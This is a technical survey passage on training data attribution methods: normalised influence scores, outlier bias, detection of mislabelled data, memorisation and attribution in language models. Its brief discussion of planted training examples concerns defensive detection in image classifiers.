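A simpler way to remove the effect of gradient length is to take the cosine between the two loss gradients, without the Hessian. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) shows that θ-RelatIF becomes this cosine when very heavy damping removes the effect of curvature.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the other scores on two simple tests. In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicted for the test example. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and trained a model on the merged classes. The top-ranked example had to come from the same original class as the test example, although the model was not given the original class labels.

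| Score | Identical class test | Identical subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Normalising raised both results whether or not the score used the Hessian. For the influence function, the result on the class test more than doubled, from 0.372 to 0.779. But results varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of about 0.3 on the class test for both the influence function and ℓ-RelatIF.

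Hanawa and colleagues present these tests as minimum requirements for an explanation that a user would find plausible. A method can fail them even if its estimates are accurate. A training example from another class can lower the test loss by helping to place the boundary between the classes. A method that accurately estimates the leave-one-out effect would then give that example a high score and fail the identical class test.

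The 2020 experiments used small models, but the contrast persists in a larger one. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and compared the ten training images that each method ranked highest for a test photograph. Gradient cosine returned visually similar images, while the influence function returned many atypical ones. This example doesn't measure how often the methods differ in this way. Language-model researchers also normalise gradients. *Influcoder* (2026) uses gradient cosine so that examples with large gradients don't dominate, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) includes unit-length gradients among the versions it compares.

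### Renormalised influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd approached the problem from computer security. An attacker who plants a few examples in a training set can make a model misclassify chosen inputs, and a defender wants to find the planted examples by their influence. The model often fits these examples very well, so gradient-based scores underestimate their influence. Theorem 4.1 in Hammoudeh and Lowd's paper explains this effect for models with one output.

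Their remedy is to replace every gradient g in a score with the unit vector g/‖g‖. They call the result renormalised influence. Applied to the checkpoint version of TracIn, it gives a score called GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity:

GAS(i, t) = Σₖ ηₖ cos(gᵢ(k), gₜ(k))

Each checkpoint now contributes a cosine, weighted only by the step size. Normalising the test gradient matters here because it stops the checkpoints with the largest test gradients from dominating the sum. The renormalised version of representer points keeps only the sign of the loss derivative and multiplies it by the feature similarity. It does not normalise the feature vectors, so an example with very large features can still score highly for many predictions.

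A renormalised influence function divides by the length of the training example's gradient, whereas θ-RelatIF divides by the length of that gradient after it has been multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Suppose training example A has a gradient of length 1 along a direction with curvature 1, and B has a gradient of length 10 along a direction with curvature 0.01. The test gradient has length 1 and lies halfway between the two directions.

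| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.71 | 707 |
| Renormalised influence function | 0.71 | 71 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Renormalising removes the advantage a training example gets from a long gradient, but not the one it gets from a flat direction of the loss. An example that is unusual in a flat direction can therefore still rank at the top for many predictions, unless damping limits that advantage.

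### Handwritten zeros among frogs and aeroplanes

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their scores on a task with an obvious right answer. They took 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "aeroplane", and trained a network to classify images as frog or aeroplane. They chose this pair of classes because networks trained on the photographs alone came closest to chance on zeros, with an error rate of 47.5%. When the training set included the zeros, the networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The added zeros were therefore responsible for those predictions, and a good score should rank them first.

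The researchers trained 30 ResNet9 networks from different random starting points. For each network, they picked a random zero from the MNIST test set and ranked all the training images by their influence on its classification. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 planted zeros rank above every photograph. A random ranking would score about 0.015, the share of zeros in the training set.

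None of the original scores consistently placed zeros among the top five images. The influence function ranked frogs highest, although the network had classified the zero as an aeroplane. The training losses explain much of this failure. The zeros look alike and look very different from the photographs, so the network learned them quickly, and their typical loss was generally several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs'. Each planted zero was nearly redundant given the other 149, and its gradient was tiny.

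Renormalising improved every score, by up to 25 times. The five highest-ranked images were now consistently zeros for every score, and GAS did best by a wide margin.

The experiment is deliberately easy, and it suits a correction based on direction because the zeros look so alike. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore ran another test with no planted images. They pre-trained networks on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned them to separate the remaining two. They chose test images that the networks misclassified between 10% and 20% of the time, removed the highest-ranked few per cent of the training images, and fine-tuned 20 new networks on the rest. Removing the images chosen by a better ranking should make the test image harder to classify.

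Across five class pairs, with 30 trials each, the renormalised scores did at least as well as the originals at every removal size. The advantage over the ordinary influence function narrowed as the researchers removed more data, while GAS kept its lead over TracIn.

This result means that normalising is a substantive change. In Barshan and colleagues' retraining experiment, the single image chosen by the influence function had at least as large an effect as the one chosen by RelatIF. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead removed whole groups of examples. A ranking by individual effect misses a group of similar, well-fitted examples, but a ranking by direction can find the group because its members all point the same way.

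Even after the whole gradient is normalised, a few layers can still dominate it. In two simulated attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the test gradient. They therefore also normalised each layer separately. In the removal test, this version did best except when they removed a large share of the data, in which case plain GAS did slightly better.

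### When the high-loss example is relevant

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, examined what normalising can lose. They compared influence functions, Datamodels, TracIn and RelatIF on four measures:

- Relevance is the average similarity between a test example and the training examples offered to explain it. The researchers used the cosine between image features from a pre-trained network.
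- Overlap is the expected share of examples that two randomly chosen explanations have in common, out of all the examples in either.
- Active domain counts the distinct training examples that appear in any explanation.
- Correctness is the share of examples in an explanation that fall under a labelling rule which the researchers had planted in the training data and which applies to the test example.

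They measured the first three on photographs of dogs and fish, and correctness on text messages labelled as spam or not spam. These are the results for explanations with two training examples.

| Score | Relevance | Overlap | Active domain | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| RelatIF | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.366 | 0.20 |

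TracIn's relevance was close to that of the influence function and Datamodels, and its explanations also repeated many examples. With ten examples per explanation, its correctness was 0.4, compared with 0.82 for the influence function and 0.3 for RelatIF. The active-domain values are useful only for comparing methods. Nematov and colleagues describe them as shares of the training set, but the published values fall as explanations get longer, which is impossible for such a share.

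Datamodels use no gradients, but the images they returned most often were also ambiguous photographs with a high loss, like those returned by the influence function and TracIn. Outlier bias therefore can't be only an artefact of gradient formulas. Including or excluding some ambiguous examples during training does change many predictions. However, datamodels repeated the same images less than the influence function did, especially in short explanations.

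RelatIF gave the most relevant and varied explanations but did worst on correctness. One of the planted rules was that messages in French are spam, though a minority were labelled legitimate. An explanation of why the model calls a French message spam should include other French messages, both those that follow the rule and those that break it. Nematov and colleagues argue that RelatIF misses these messages because they have a high loss, especially those that break the rule, and RelatIF excludes high-loss examples as outliers.

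In a two-class model the residual cancels, so RelatIF removes the advantage that a high loss would otherwise give but doesn't penalise it. The French messages are then ranked on gradient direction alone, against a large number of well-fitted messages. An ambiguous example can still rank highly. Bacha and George used gradient cosine to find the most harmful training images for a sheep that their network mistook for a dog, and one of the top two showed a dog and a sheep together.

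The correctness measure may also overstate how well the influence function performs. If the rule-breakers have a high loss, they could rank highly for many messages, French or not. The test counts them as correct when the message is French but doesn't measure how often they rank highly for other messages. The experiment still shows that the same examples can be noise in one explanation and essential in another, and that a correction which ignores the residual can drop them.

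### AIDE

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the high-loss examples but requiring them to resemble the test example. The method starts from ordinary influence scores and has three steps.

1. It keeps only training examples with unusually large scores. A positive score must exceed the upper quartile of all the scores by at least three times the distance between the quartiles, and a negative score must fall below the lower quartile by as much.
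2. It sorts these examples into four groups, according to whether the score is positive or negative and whether the training label matches the test example's.
3. From each group, it selects a small set that maximises a weighted sum of influence, proximity and diversity. Proximity is the similarity between the model's internal features for the training and test examples, and diversity is one minus the average similarity within the set.

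An outlier can appear in an explanation under this scheme, but usually only if it is close to the test example. The reported experiments used weights of 0.8 for proximity, 0.2 for influence and 0.5 for diversity, which the researchers found by trial. The balance also depends on the scale of the influence scores, so there is little reason to expect the same weights to suit another model.

Examples with positive scores support the prediction. Those with a matching label support it directly, while those with the other label support it by contrast, showing what the other class looks like. Examples with negative scores oppose the prediction, directly if they have the other label and by contrast if they have the matching one. AIDE shows both supporting groups for a correct prediction, the direct supporters and opponents for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a mistake.

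In one case, a network mistook a fish in a photograph for a dog. People appeared in both the supporting and the opposing photographs, which suggested that the network associated people with dogs. The researchers then found other fish photographs containing people that the network had misclassified.

They repeated the test with planted rules and measured separately how well each method found the messages that followed a rule and the messages that broke it. For the French rule, they had added 88 French messages labelled as spam and 22 labelled as legitimate. Under the other rules, short messages with a question mark were spam, and messages with four consecutive digits were legitimate. The table gives the correctness for messages that followed the rule, then for those that broke it.

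| Method | French messages | Short questions | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Influence function | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Datamodels | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| RelatIF | 0.59, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.10 | 0.31, 0.15 |
| TracIn | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.38 | 0.37, 0.31 |

AIDE's advantage over the plain influence function is small for two of the rules and large only for the short questions. RelatIF misses the rule-breakers more often than the followers, which is consistent with the rule-breakers depending more on a large residual to rank at the top. TracIn also does poorly, even though it has no correction for high loss, so suppressing high-loss examples can't be the only reason a method fails this test.

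AIDE also avoided most of the repetition. In a separate test, Nematov and colleagues paired each of 100 messages with its ten most similar and ten least similar messages, then compared the explanations within each pair. AIDE and RelatIF did about equally well, and both gave similar explanations for similar messages and different explanations for different ones. The influence function and Datamodels distinguished similar pairs from dissimilar ones less clearly, and TracIn often gave the same explanation for quite different messages.

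Part of AIDE's success comes from measuring similarity directly. A French message probably lies near other French messages in the model's features, so weighting proximity heavily helps AIDE find both examples that follow the rule and examples that break it. Proximity doesn't show whether an example affected the prediction, and only the filter on influence scores ties the selection to training. The researchers tested AIDE only on two-class problems. Most of the 33 volunteers who rated its explanations found them helpful, but they saw no explanations from other methods for comparison.

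## Using high scores to find mislabelled data

Outlier bias is useful for cleaning a dataset, although it is a nuisance in explanations. Attribution scores tend to rank first the examples that the model fits badly, or fits only by memorising them, and these are the examples to check for wrong labels. The usual score for this task is self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. The procedure has four steps.

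1. Train a model on the data, errors included.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example.
3. Sort the examples by score and have a person check the labels from the top until time or money runs out.
4. Correct the wrong labels and retrain.

According to *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025), a mislabelled example scores highly because the other training examples give the model too little information to fit its label, so the fit depends on the example itself. A detector can also use an example's influence on a validation set, since a wrong label should raise the validation loss, as in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025). This method requires a second dataset with trustworthy labels, whereas self-influence requires only the training data.

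To test a detector, researchers usually change a known share of the labels and see where those examples rank. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, changes 10% of the labels and ranks 5,000 training examples. It reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

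### How many errors the ranking finds

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, ran this test on a tenth of MNIST, or 6,000 handwritten digits. They gave random labels to 10% of the images and trained a network with two hidden layers. According to the blog post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, the top tenth of the self-influence ranking contained about 60% of the errors. Bae and colleagues themselves report the share in the top fifth, which was more than 80% when they ranked the images by the response that influence functions approximate in a deep network.

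If both figures hold for the same ranking, checking the first 600 images finds about 360 errors, and checking the next 600 finds roughly 120 more. The yield drops from 60% to about 20%, while checking images at random would yield 10% throughout. This test used random checking as its only baseline, so it doesn't show whether sorting by loss would have worked equally well.

Success at this task also doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of removing an example. In one of Bae and colleagues' comparisons, the influence function's estimates for a small network had a correlation of only 0.03 with the changes in test loss after retraining, compared with 0.999 for logistic regression. Most of the mismatch arises because retraining starts from fresh parameters, damping holds the estimated parameters near their old values, and training usually stops before it converges. None of these factors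 prevents a badly fitted example from getting a high self-influence.

The choice of attribution method often makes little difference either. *f-INE* (2025), whose score accounts for randomness between training runs, deliberately mislabels 20% of MNIST and finds almost the same share of the errors as TracIn at each inspection budget. It beats influence functions by only 3.8% on average, though it beats TRAK, a faster gradient-based method, by 13.9%. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar AUCs for all the methods it compares on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that most of these scores contain the training residual, which accounts for much of their ability to find mislabelled examples.

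*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* studies a different problem, in which the label errors all go in one direction. It trains a network to tell 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s, then scores each training image by its average influence on the test images the network misclassifies. At a suitable threshold, the score flags almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. With about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 images, this means roughly 1,070 errors are correctly flagged, with 42 false alarms.

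This is a far better yield than in the test by Bae and colleagues, but the task is easier because the test labels are known to be correct and every wrong label pushes the network towards the same mistake. Self-influence might do worse here, because similar images with the same wrong label lower one another's residuals.

On chest X-rays, the study flips 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Wrong labels again tend to score higher, but many correct ones score highly too. For one test image, three of the ten most harmful scans have flipped labels, which is weak evidence on its own. If the classes are balanced, about a tenth of all the labels are wrong, and ten randomly chosen scans would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time. The study computes the Hessian for the last layer only, which may partly explain the weaker result.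 It does not compare the scores with a loss baseline on either dataset.

### What self-influence adds to the loss

For logistic regression, self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by a measure of how unusual the input is. Sorting by residual gives the same order as sorting by loss, so only the input factor can make a ranking by self-influence differ from a ranking by loss. This factor can reveal a mislabelled example that has a low loss because its unusual input has pulled the fit towards the wrong label. But careless labelling also affects ordinary inputs, and the factor can be misleading for these because it is small for them.

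Suppose an ordinary photograph is mislabelled and an unusual one is labelled correctly. The model gives their labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and their input factors are 1 and 4, respectively. The mislabelled photograph has the higher loss, 2.3 against 0.7, but the lower self-influence, 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 against 4 × 0.5² = 1.0. A person checking labels from highest to lowest self-influence would therefore check the correct label first.

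*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a loss-based ranking among its baselines. Its own method starts from the formula for a training example's influence on a whole dataset. The Hessian and the summed gradient of that dataset are the same for every training example, so only the example's own gradient varies. Chhabra and colleagues assume that most training examples help the model and that the few harmful ones have unusual gradients. They therefore drop the Hessian, look for outliers among the gradients, remove the corresponding examples and retrain.

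They try three ways to find outliers: the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, the gradient's length, and an isolation forest. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that are isolated after few splits. Ranking by length is the same as ranking by self-influence with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. The method's weakness is that helpful examples can also have unusual gradients. Whether an example helps or harms depends on the direction of its gradient relative to the summed gradient, which length doesn't measure.

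In a toy experiment, better error detection did not always lead to a better model. The training set had 250 points, 20 of them with wrong labels. Both size-based versions detected outliers with 98% accuracy, but removing the points they flagged lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%, a difference of only three of the 100 test points. The isolation forest detected outliers with 96% accuracy, and removing the points it flagged raised test accuracy to 96%. The loss-based ranking's detection accuracy was 82%, which is hard to interpret because flagging nothing would have scored 92% if the measure counts all 250 points.

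The larger experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with real labelling mistakes by human annotators. Chhabra and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training images that each method ranked most suspicious, and retrained. The loss row in the table ranks images by the probability of the given label, which produces the same order as the loss. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways to approximate the inverse Hessian. The values are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

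| Ranking | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Loss | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Self-influence, LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| Self-influence, DataInf | 91.41 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 |
| Gradient outliers, absolute sum | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Gradient outliers, length | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
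| Gradient outliers, isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

Loss beats self-influence in five of the eight comparisons, and the largest gain from self-influence is 0.7 points. The best gradient-outlier version on each dataset beats loss by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but no version is best on all four. Both size-based versions fall below loss on one dataset. The isolation forest never falls below loss and beats it by at most 0.5 points.

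Even these gaps may be partly due to chance. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, ranking by gradient length gave 84.48% after removing 2.5% of the data and 82.99% after removing 5%. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods. Also, when 40% of the labels are wrong, removing 5% of the data can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors.

The extra computation is modest because these scores use only the last layer's gradients. On CIFAR-10, self-influence took about 30 seconds with LiSSA and 5 with DataInf, while gradient length took less than a second. On CIFAR-100, the times were 95, 12 and 9 seconds. The loss needs only a forward pass through the network. In these experiments, the extra computation raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and often not at all, so loss is a sensible first choice unless there is reason to suspect errors among unusual inputs.

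### Rare examples that look like errors

A rare example with a correct label can have the same self-influence as an ordinary example with a wrong one. Work on memorisation explains why. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives Vitaly Feldman's definition of how far a model memorises the label y of an example:

memorisation = Pr(model predicts y after training with the example) − Pr(model predicts y after training without it)

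This score is a leave-one-out effect of the example on its own prediction, measured in accuracy instead of loss. An ordinary photograph of a cat might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because the other cats in the training data are enough to classify it. If it were labelled "dog", it might score 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. A correctly labelled photograph of a hairless cat in a towel could also score 0.95, if the training data contains nothing like it.

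Measuring the score exactly would take separate training runs for each example. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the shortcut that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used in 2020. They left 30% of the training data out of each run and averaged over many runs, so every run provided information about every example. With 500 runs, for instance, each example would be absent from about 150.

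*Random Label Prediction Heads* also argues that the score measures generalisation. A large network fits almost every training label, so the first probability is close to 1 and the score depends on whether the model can work out the label from the other examples. It can't if the label is wrong, because the other examples contradict it, or if the input is rare, because none of them resemble it. A model trained without the example will often be confident of a different label if the given label is wrong, and unsure if the input is rare. The score doesn't show this difference because it uses only how often the model predicts the given label.

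*APEX* (2026) notes that high memorisation scores tend to occur on atypical or hard examples. It also cites work that separates atypical examples from hard ones by the kind of uncertainty they cause. Collecting more similar examples reduces uncertainty about a rare input but not uncertainty that comes from noise.

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found that several measures together can distinguish more than one can. They ranked images by how well the dataset represents them, using five measures:

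- the distance to the decision boundary;
- the change in the model's output after further training on other data;
- the agreement among many different models;
- the average confidence of those models; and
- whether models trained with differential privacy, which limits and blurs the effect of each example, still classify the image correctly.

The five rankings mostly agreed, but their disagreements helped identify different kinds of unusual images. Ordinary models classified some images confidently, but these images lay near the decision boundary, and models trained with differential privacy failed on them. Carlini and colleagues call these memorised exceptions. Among pictures of shirts, they included some that looked like dresses or shorts. Other images scored well on the ordinary measures and poorly only on the privacy measure. These were uncommon but valid variants, including every handwritten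 1 with a serif in the MNIST training set.

Carlini and colleagues also considered ranking images by the length of the loss gradient, but rejected it because the results varied significantly between pre-trained models. The examples that gradient-outlier methods flag as possibly mislabelled may therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

### What removing rare examples costs

Carlini and colleagues sorted training images by their distance from the decision boundary and trained new models on parts of the ranking to see which examples a model needs. On MNIST, the least typical images always gave better models than the same number of the most typical ones, and 5,000 of the least typical were enough for almost 99% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, typical images were better for small training sets, but the least typical ones gave higher accuracy beyond about 20,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset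 of clothing pictures, the least typical images became better at about 10,000.

When more than 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are kept, discarding atypical images lowers accuracy more than discarding the same number of typical ones, even though some atypical images are mislabelled. Models trained only on typical images did very well on typical test images and lost accuracy almost entirely on atypical ones, so average accuracy can hide much of the drop on atypical images.

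Leaving errors in place is harmful too. Adding 10% label noise to a training set of 5,000 images lowered accuracy by about 10%, whichever part of the ranking the images came from. But only about a tenth of the 5,000 least typical images met the definition of a memorised exception, so deleting all 5,000 would remove about nine other images for each exception.

Deleting correctly labelled data does harm when many rare examples are lost together. When Carlini and colleagues removed single MNIST images and retrained, they found no statistically significant change in the prediction for any test image. A few mistaken deletions therefore matter little, but an automatic filter that removes the top tenth of a ranking can eliminate whole variants. In the test by Bae and colleagues, the top tenth would have contained about 240 correctly labelled digits, which a person checking the list would keep.

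### Hard-sample bias in data selection

The same weakness causes a different mistake when people select training data by high self-influence, because they keep the suspicious examples instead of removing them. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026) call this hard-sample bias in *TAKE*. They study dataset distillation, which replaces a large dataset with a tiny one that should train a model almost as well. They shrink text datasets to 0.1% of the original size or to 20 examples per class, so a few noisy examples can do real harm.

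Their first proposition assumes that, at the final checkpoint, the gradients of clean examples have length at most ε and those of noisy examples have length at least δ. The mean self-influence of the noisy examples then exceeds that of the clean ones by at least

(δ² − cε²)/λ

where λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and c is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The proof gives the noisy examples the smallest self-influence that their gradient length allows and the clean ones the largest. The bound is positive only if δ/ε exceeds √c. Vo and colleagues call this a mild condition, but c can be enormous. With a ratio of 271,000, like the one that Li and colleagues found for the last layer of an image classifier, noisy gradients would have to be more than 520 times as long as clean ones. The bias can still occur below that threshold, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

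The proposed remedy uses the whole training run and favours examples that the model fits well. Each example gets the score

κ = Σₜ k(t)/I(t)

where I(t) is the length of its gradient at checkpoint t, relative to the other examples, and the weight k(t) shrinks as training proceeds. An example that the model learns early has a short gradient at many heavily weighted checkpoints, so its score is high. A wrong label that the model memorises late gains little. These scores become weights in a second step, which selects synthetic texts that together cover the weighted dataset. This also avoids a separate problem with taking the top of any ranking, which can fill the selection with near copies.

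Vo and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the checkpoints. They trained new models on the distilled datasets and measured their test accuracy. AG News contains news articles sorted by topic, and QQP contains pairs of questions.

| Weighting | AG News, logistic regression | AG News, BERT | QQP, logistic regression | QQP, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 75.82 | 80.94 | 58.80 | 63.66 |
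| Final checkpoint only | 75.24 | 78.28 | 58.32 | 62.19 |
| All checkpoints equally | 76.13 | 83.47 | 59.44 | 64.78 |
| Early checkpoints most | 77.07 | 86.50 | 60.04 | 66.29 |

Using the whole run clearly helps, especially for BERT. But the final-checkpoint row also divides by the gradient length, so it favours the examples with the lowest scores and does not test selection by high self-influence. Vo and colleagues attribute its poor results to the model having memorised the difficult examples by then, which shortens their gradients. But they assume in their first proposition that noisy examples still have long gradients at the end, and both can't be true of the same checkpoint. The scoring model is also just a linear layer on fixed text features, which has too few parameters to memorise many wrong labels among 120,000 news articles. The final checkpoint may instead do badly because it puts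 most of the weight on the easiest and most repetitive texts.

The remedy doesn't separate rare examples from wrong labels either, because both take longer to learn and so get low weights. That may be worthwhile when only 120 news articles are kept. Carlini and colleagues also found that typical examples worked better than atypical ones in small training sets from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, though not from MNIST. But when half the data is kept, the same weighting could discard the rare examples that a larger training set benefits from most.

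## High-loss tokens and documents in language models

A language model is a classifier that makes one prediction per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier, with the actual next token as the label. A document of 500 tokens is therefore about 500 classification problems, and its gradient is the sum or average of their gradients.

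Each token's gradient contains a residual equal to one minus the probability the model gives that token. Poorly predicted tokens therefore supply most of a document's gradient, while confidently predicted ones supply almost none. This can hide the most relevant token. For example, if a model has learned from a document that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, it will probably predict "Warsaw" in that document with confidence, so the word will add little to the document's score.

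Suppose every token's gradient has length 1 before multiplication by the residual. Document A has one token that states a fact. The model gives this token a probability of 0.99, and its gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient. The other 100 tokens in A are unrelated to the test example. Document B has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5, and each has a cosine of only 0.001 with the test gradient. A scores 0.01 and B scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.05, so the irrelevant document ranks higher. Without the residuals, A would score 1 and B would score 0.1.

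### A margin for a large vocabulary

A photograph can lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, but a next token has tens or hundreds of thousands of possible classes. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replace the two-class margin with the log-odds of the correct class against all the others combined:

f = log(p/(1 − p))

If f is the log-odds of the correct token, the cross-entropy loss is exactly log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the two-class formula with f in place of the margin. The log-odds is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of one half.

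Datamodels (Ilyas et al.) instead uses a margin that compares the correct class only with its strongest rival. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and a thousand other tokens share the remaining 0.9 equally, the correct token is the model's best guess, with a margin of 4.7 over any single rival. But its log-odds is −2.2, its loss is 2.3 and its residual is 0.9, the same as if one wrong token had a probability of 0.9. A token can therefore have a high loss just because many continuations are reasonable, as at the start of a sentence, even when the model has not made an error or faced a close call between two options.

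*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two losses are related for any number of classes.

1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the correct token's logit and pⱼ with respect to the logit of any other token j.
2. The derivatives of the negative log-odds, −f, are −1 and pⱼ/(1 − p).
3. Each derivative in step 1 is (1 − p) times its counterpart in step 2. The logits depend on the parameters in the same way under both losses, so

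gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The two gradients for a single token point in the same direction and differ only in length, but for a whole document they can point in different directions because 1 − p varies from token to token.

### TRAK's confidence factor

TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the log-odds f, but it then multiplies the residual back in.

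1. Compute the gradient of f for every training example and shrink it with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. Call the result φ, and let Φ be the matrix of these vectors for all the training examples.
2. Score training example i for test example t as φₜ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).
3. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and set small scores to zero.

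The formula in the second step is a simplified Newton step for logistic regression. Park and colleagues dropped the leverage correction and the p(1 − p) weights because these terms made little difference, but kept the factor 1 − pᵢ, which they call Q. This factor belongs in an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, as the residual does in an influence function.

Multiplying by Q exactly restores the cross-entropy gradient when each example has a single label, but a document has many. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) extends TRAK to language models by averaging the output function over all of a document's next-token predictions, and its version omits Q. Yu and colleagues instead set Q to one minus the average probability of the document's tokens. This single factor per document can't restore the separate factor for each token. Their version therefore gives every token in a document equal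 weight, however confident the model's prediction, but still gives more weight to documents that the model predicts poorly overall.

### Tracing made-up facts

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark) from invented facts to find out which scores locate the source of a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on two kinds of fact.

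In the function task, each fact is an invented function that always returns the same invented value. Documents of 109 to 170 words present the fact in forms such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a set of software tests. The test question has the form "The output of f(67) is", and no document about a fact uses that wording or a number from the range set aside for questions. A harder version adds one decoy for every document, a single line that copies the wording of the question and ends with the right value but names a different function.

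In the routing task, each fact is a rule for sorting everyday objects into one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to Birch, whatever their other properties. The test question describes the object with a new noun and a new combination of properties.

If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would score 0.01 to 0.02. The table averages recall over several values of N with 50 facts. EK-FAC is an influence function that efficiently approximates the inverse Hessian, and TrackStar compares gradients after scaling them to unit length. The "top 10" columns average only the ten highest token scores in each document.

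| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions, TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| With decoys, gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With decoys, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
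| With decoys, TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Routing, gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Routing, TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Switching to log-odds and keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall for all six methods. Averaged over all tasks and settings, the gains ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product.

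The token scores help explain the improvement. In the function task without decoys, the answer token filled 5 to 11 times its proportional share of the top ten positions under log-odds, and 0.2 to 1.3 times under cross-entropy. One routing document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy, where the item names scored highest, and 12th under log-odds, where the words "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest.

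Without decoys, changing the loss accounts for almost all of the improvement. With decoys, much of the improvement from keeping ten tokens comes from removing a length effect. A decoy has about 12 tokens and a document about a fact has about 240, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the relevant tokens far more in the document than in the decoy. Even with no token selection, summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99.

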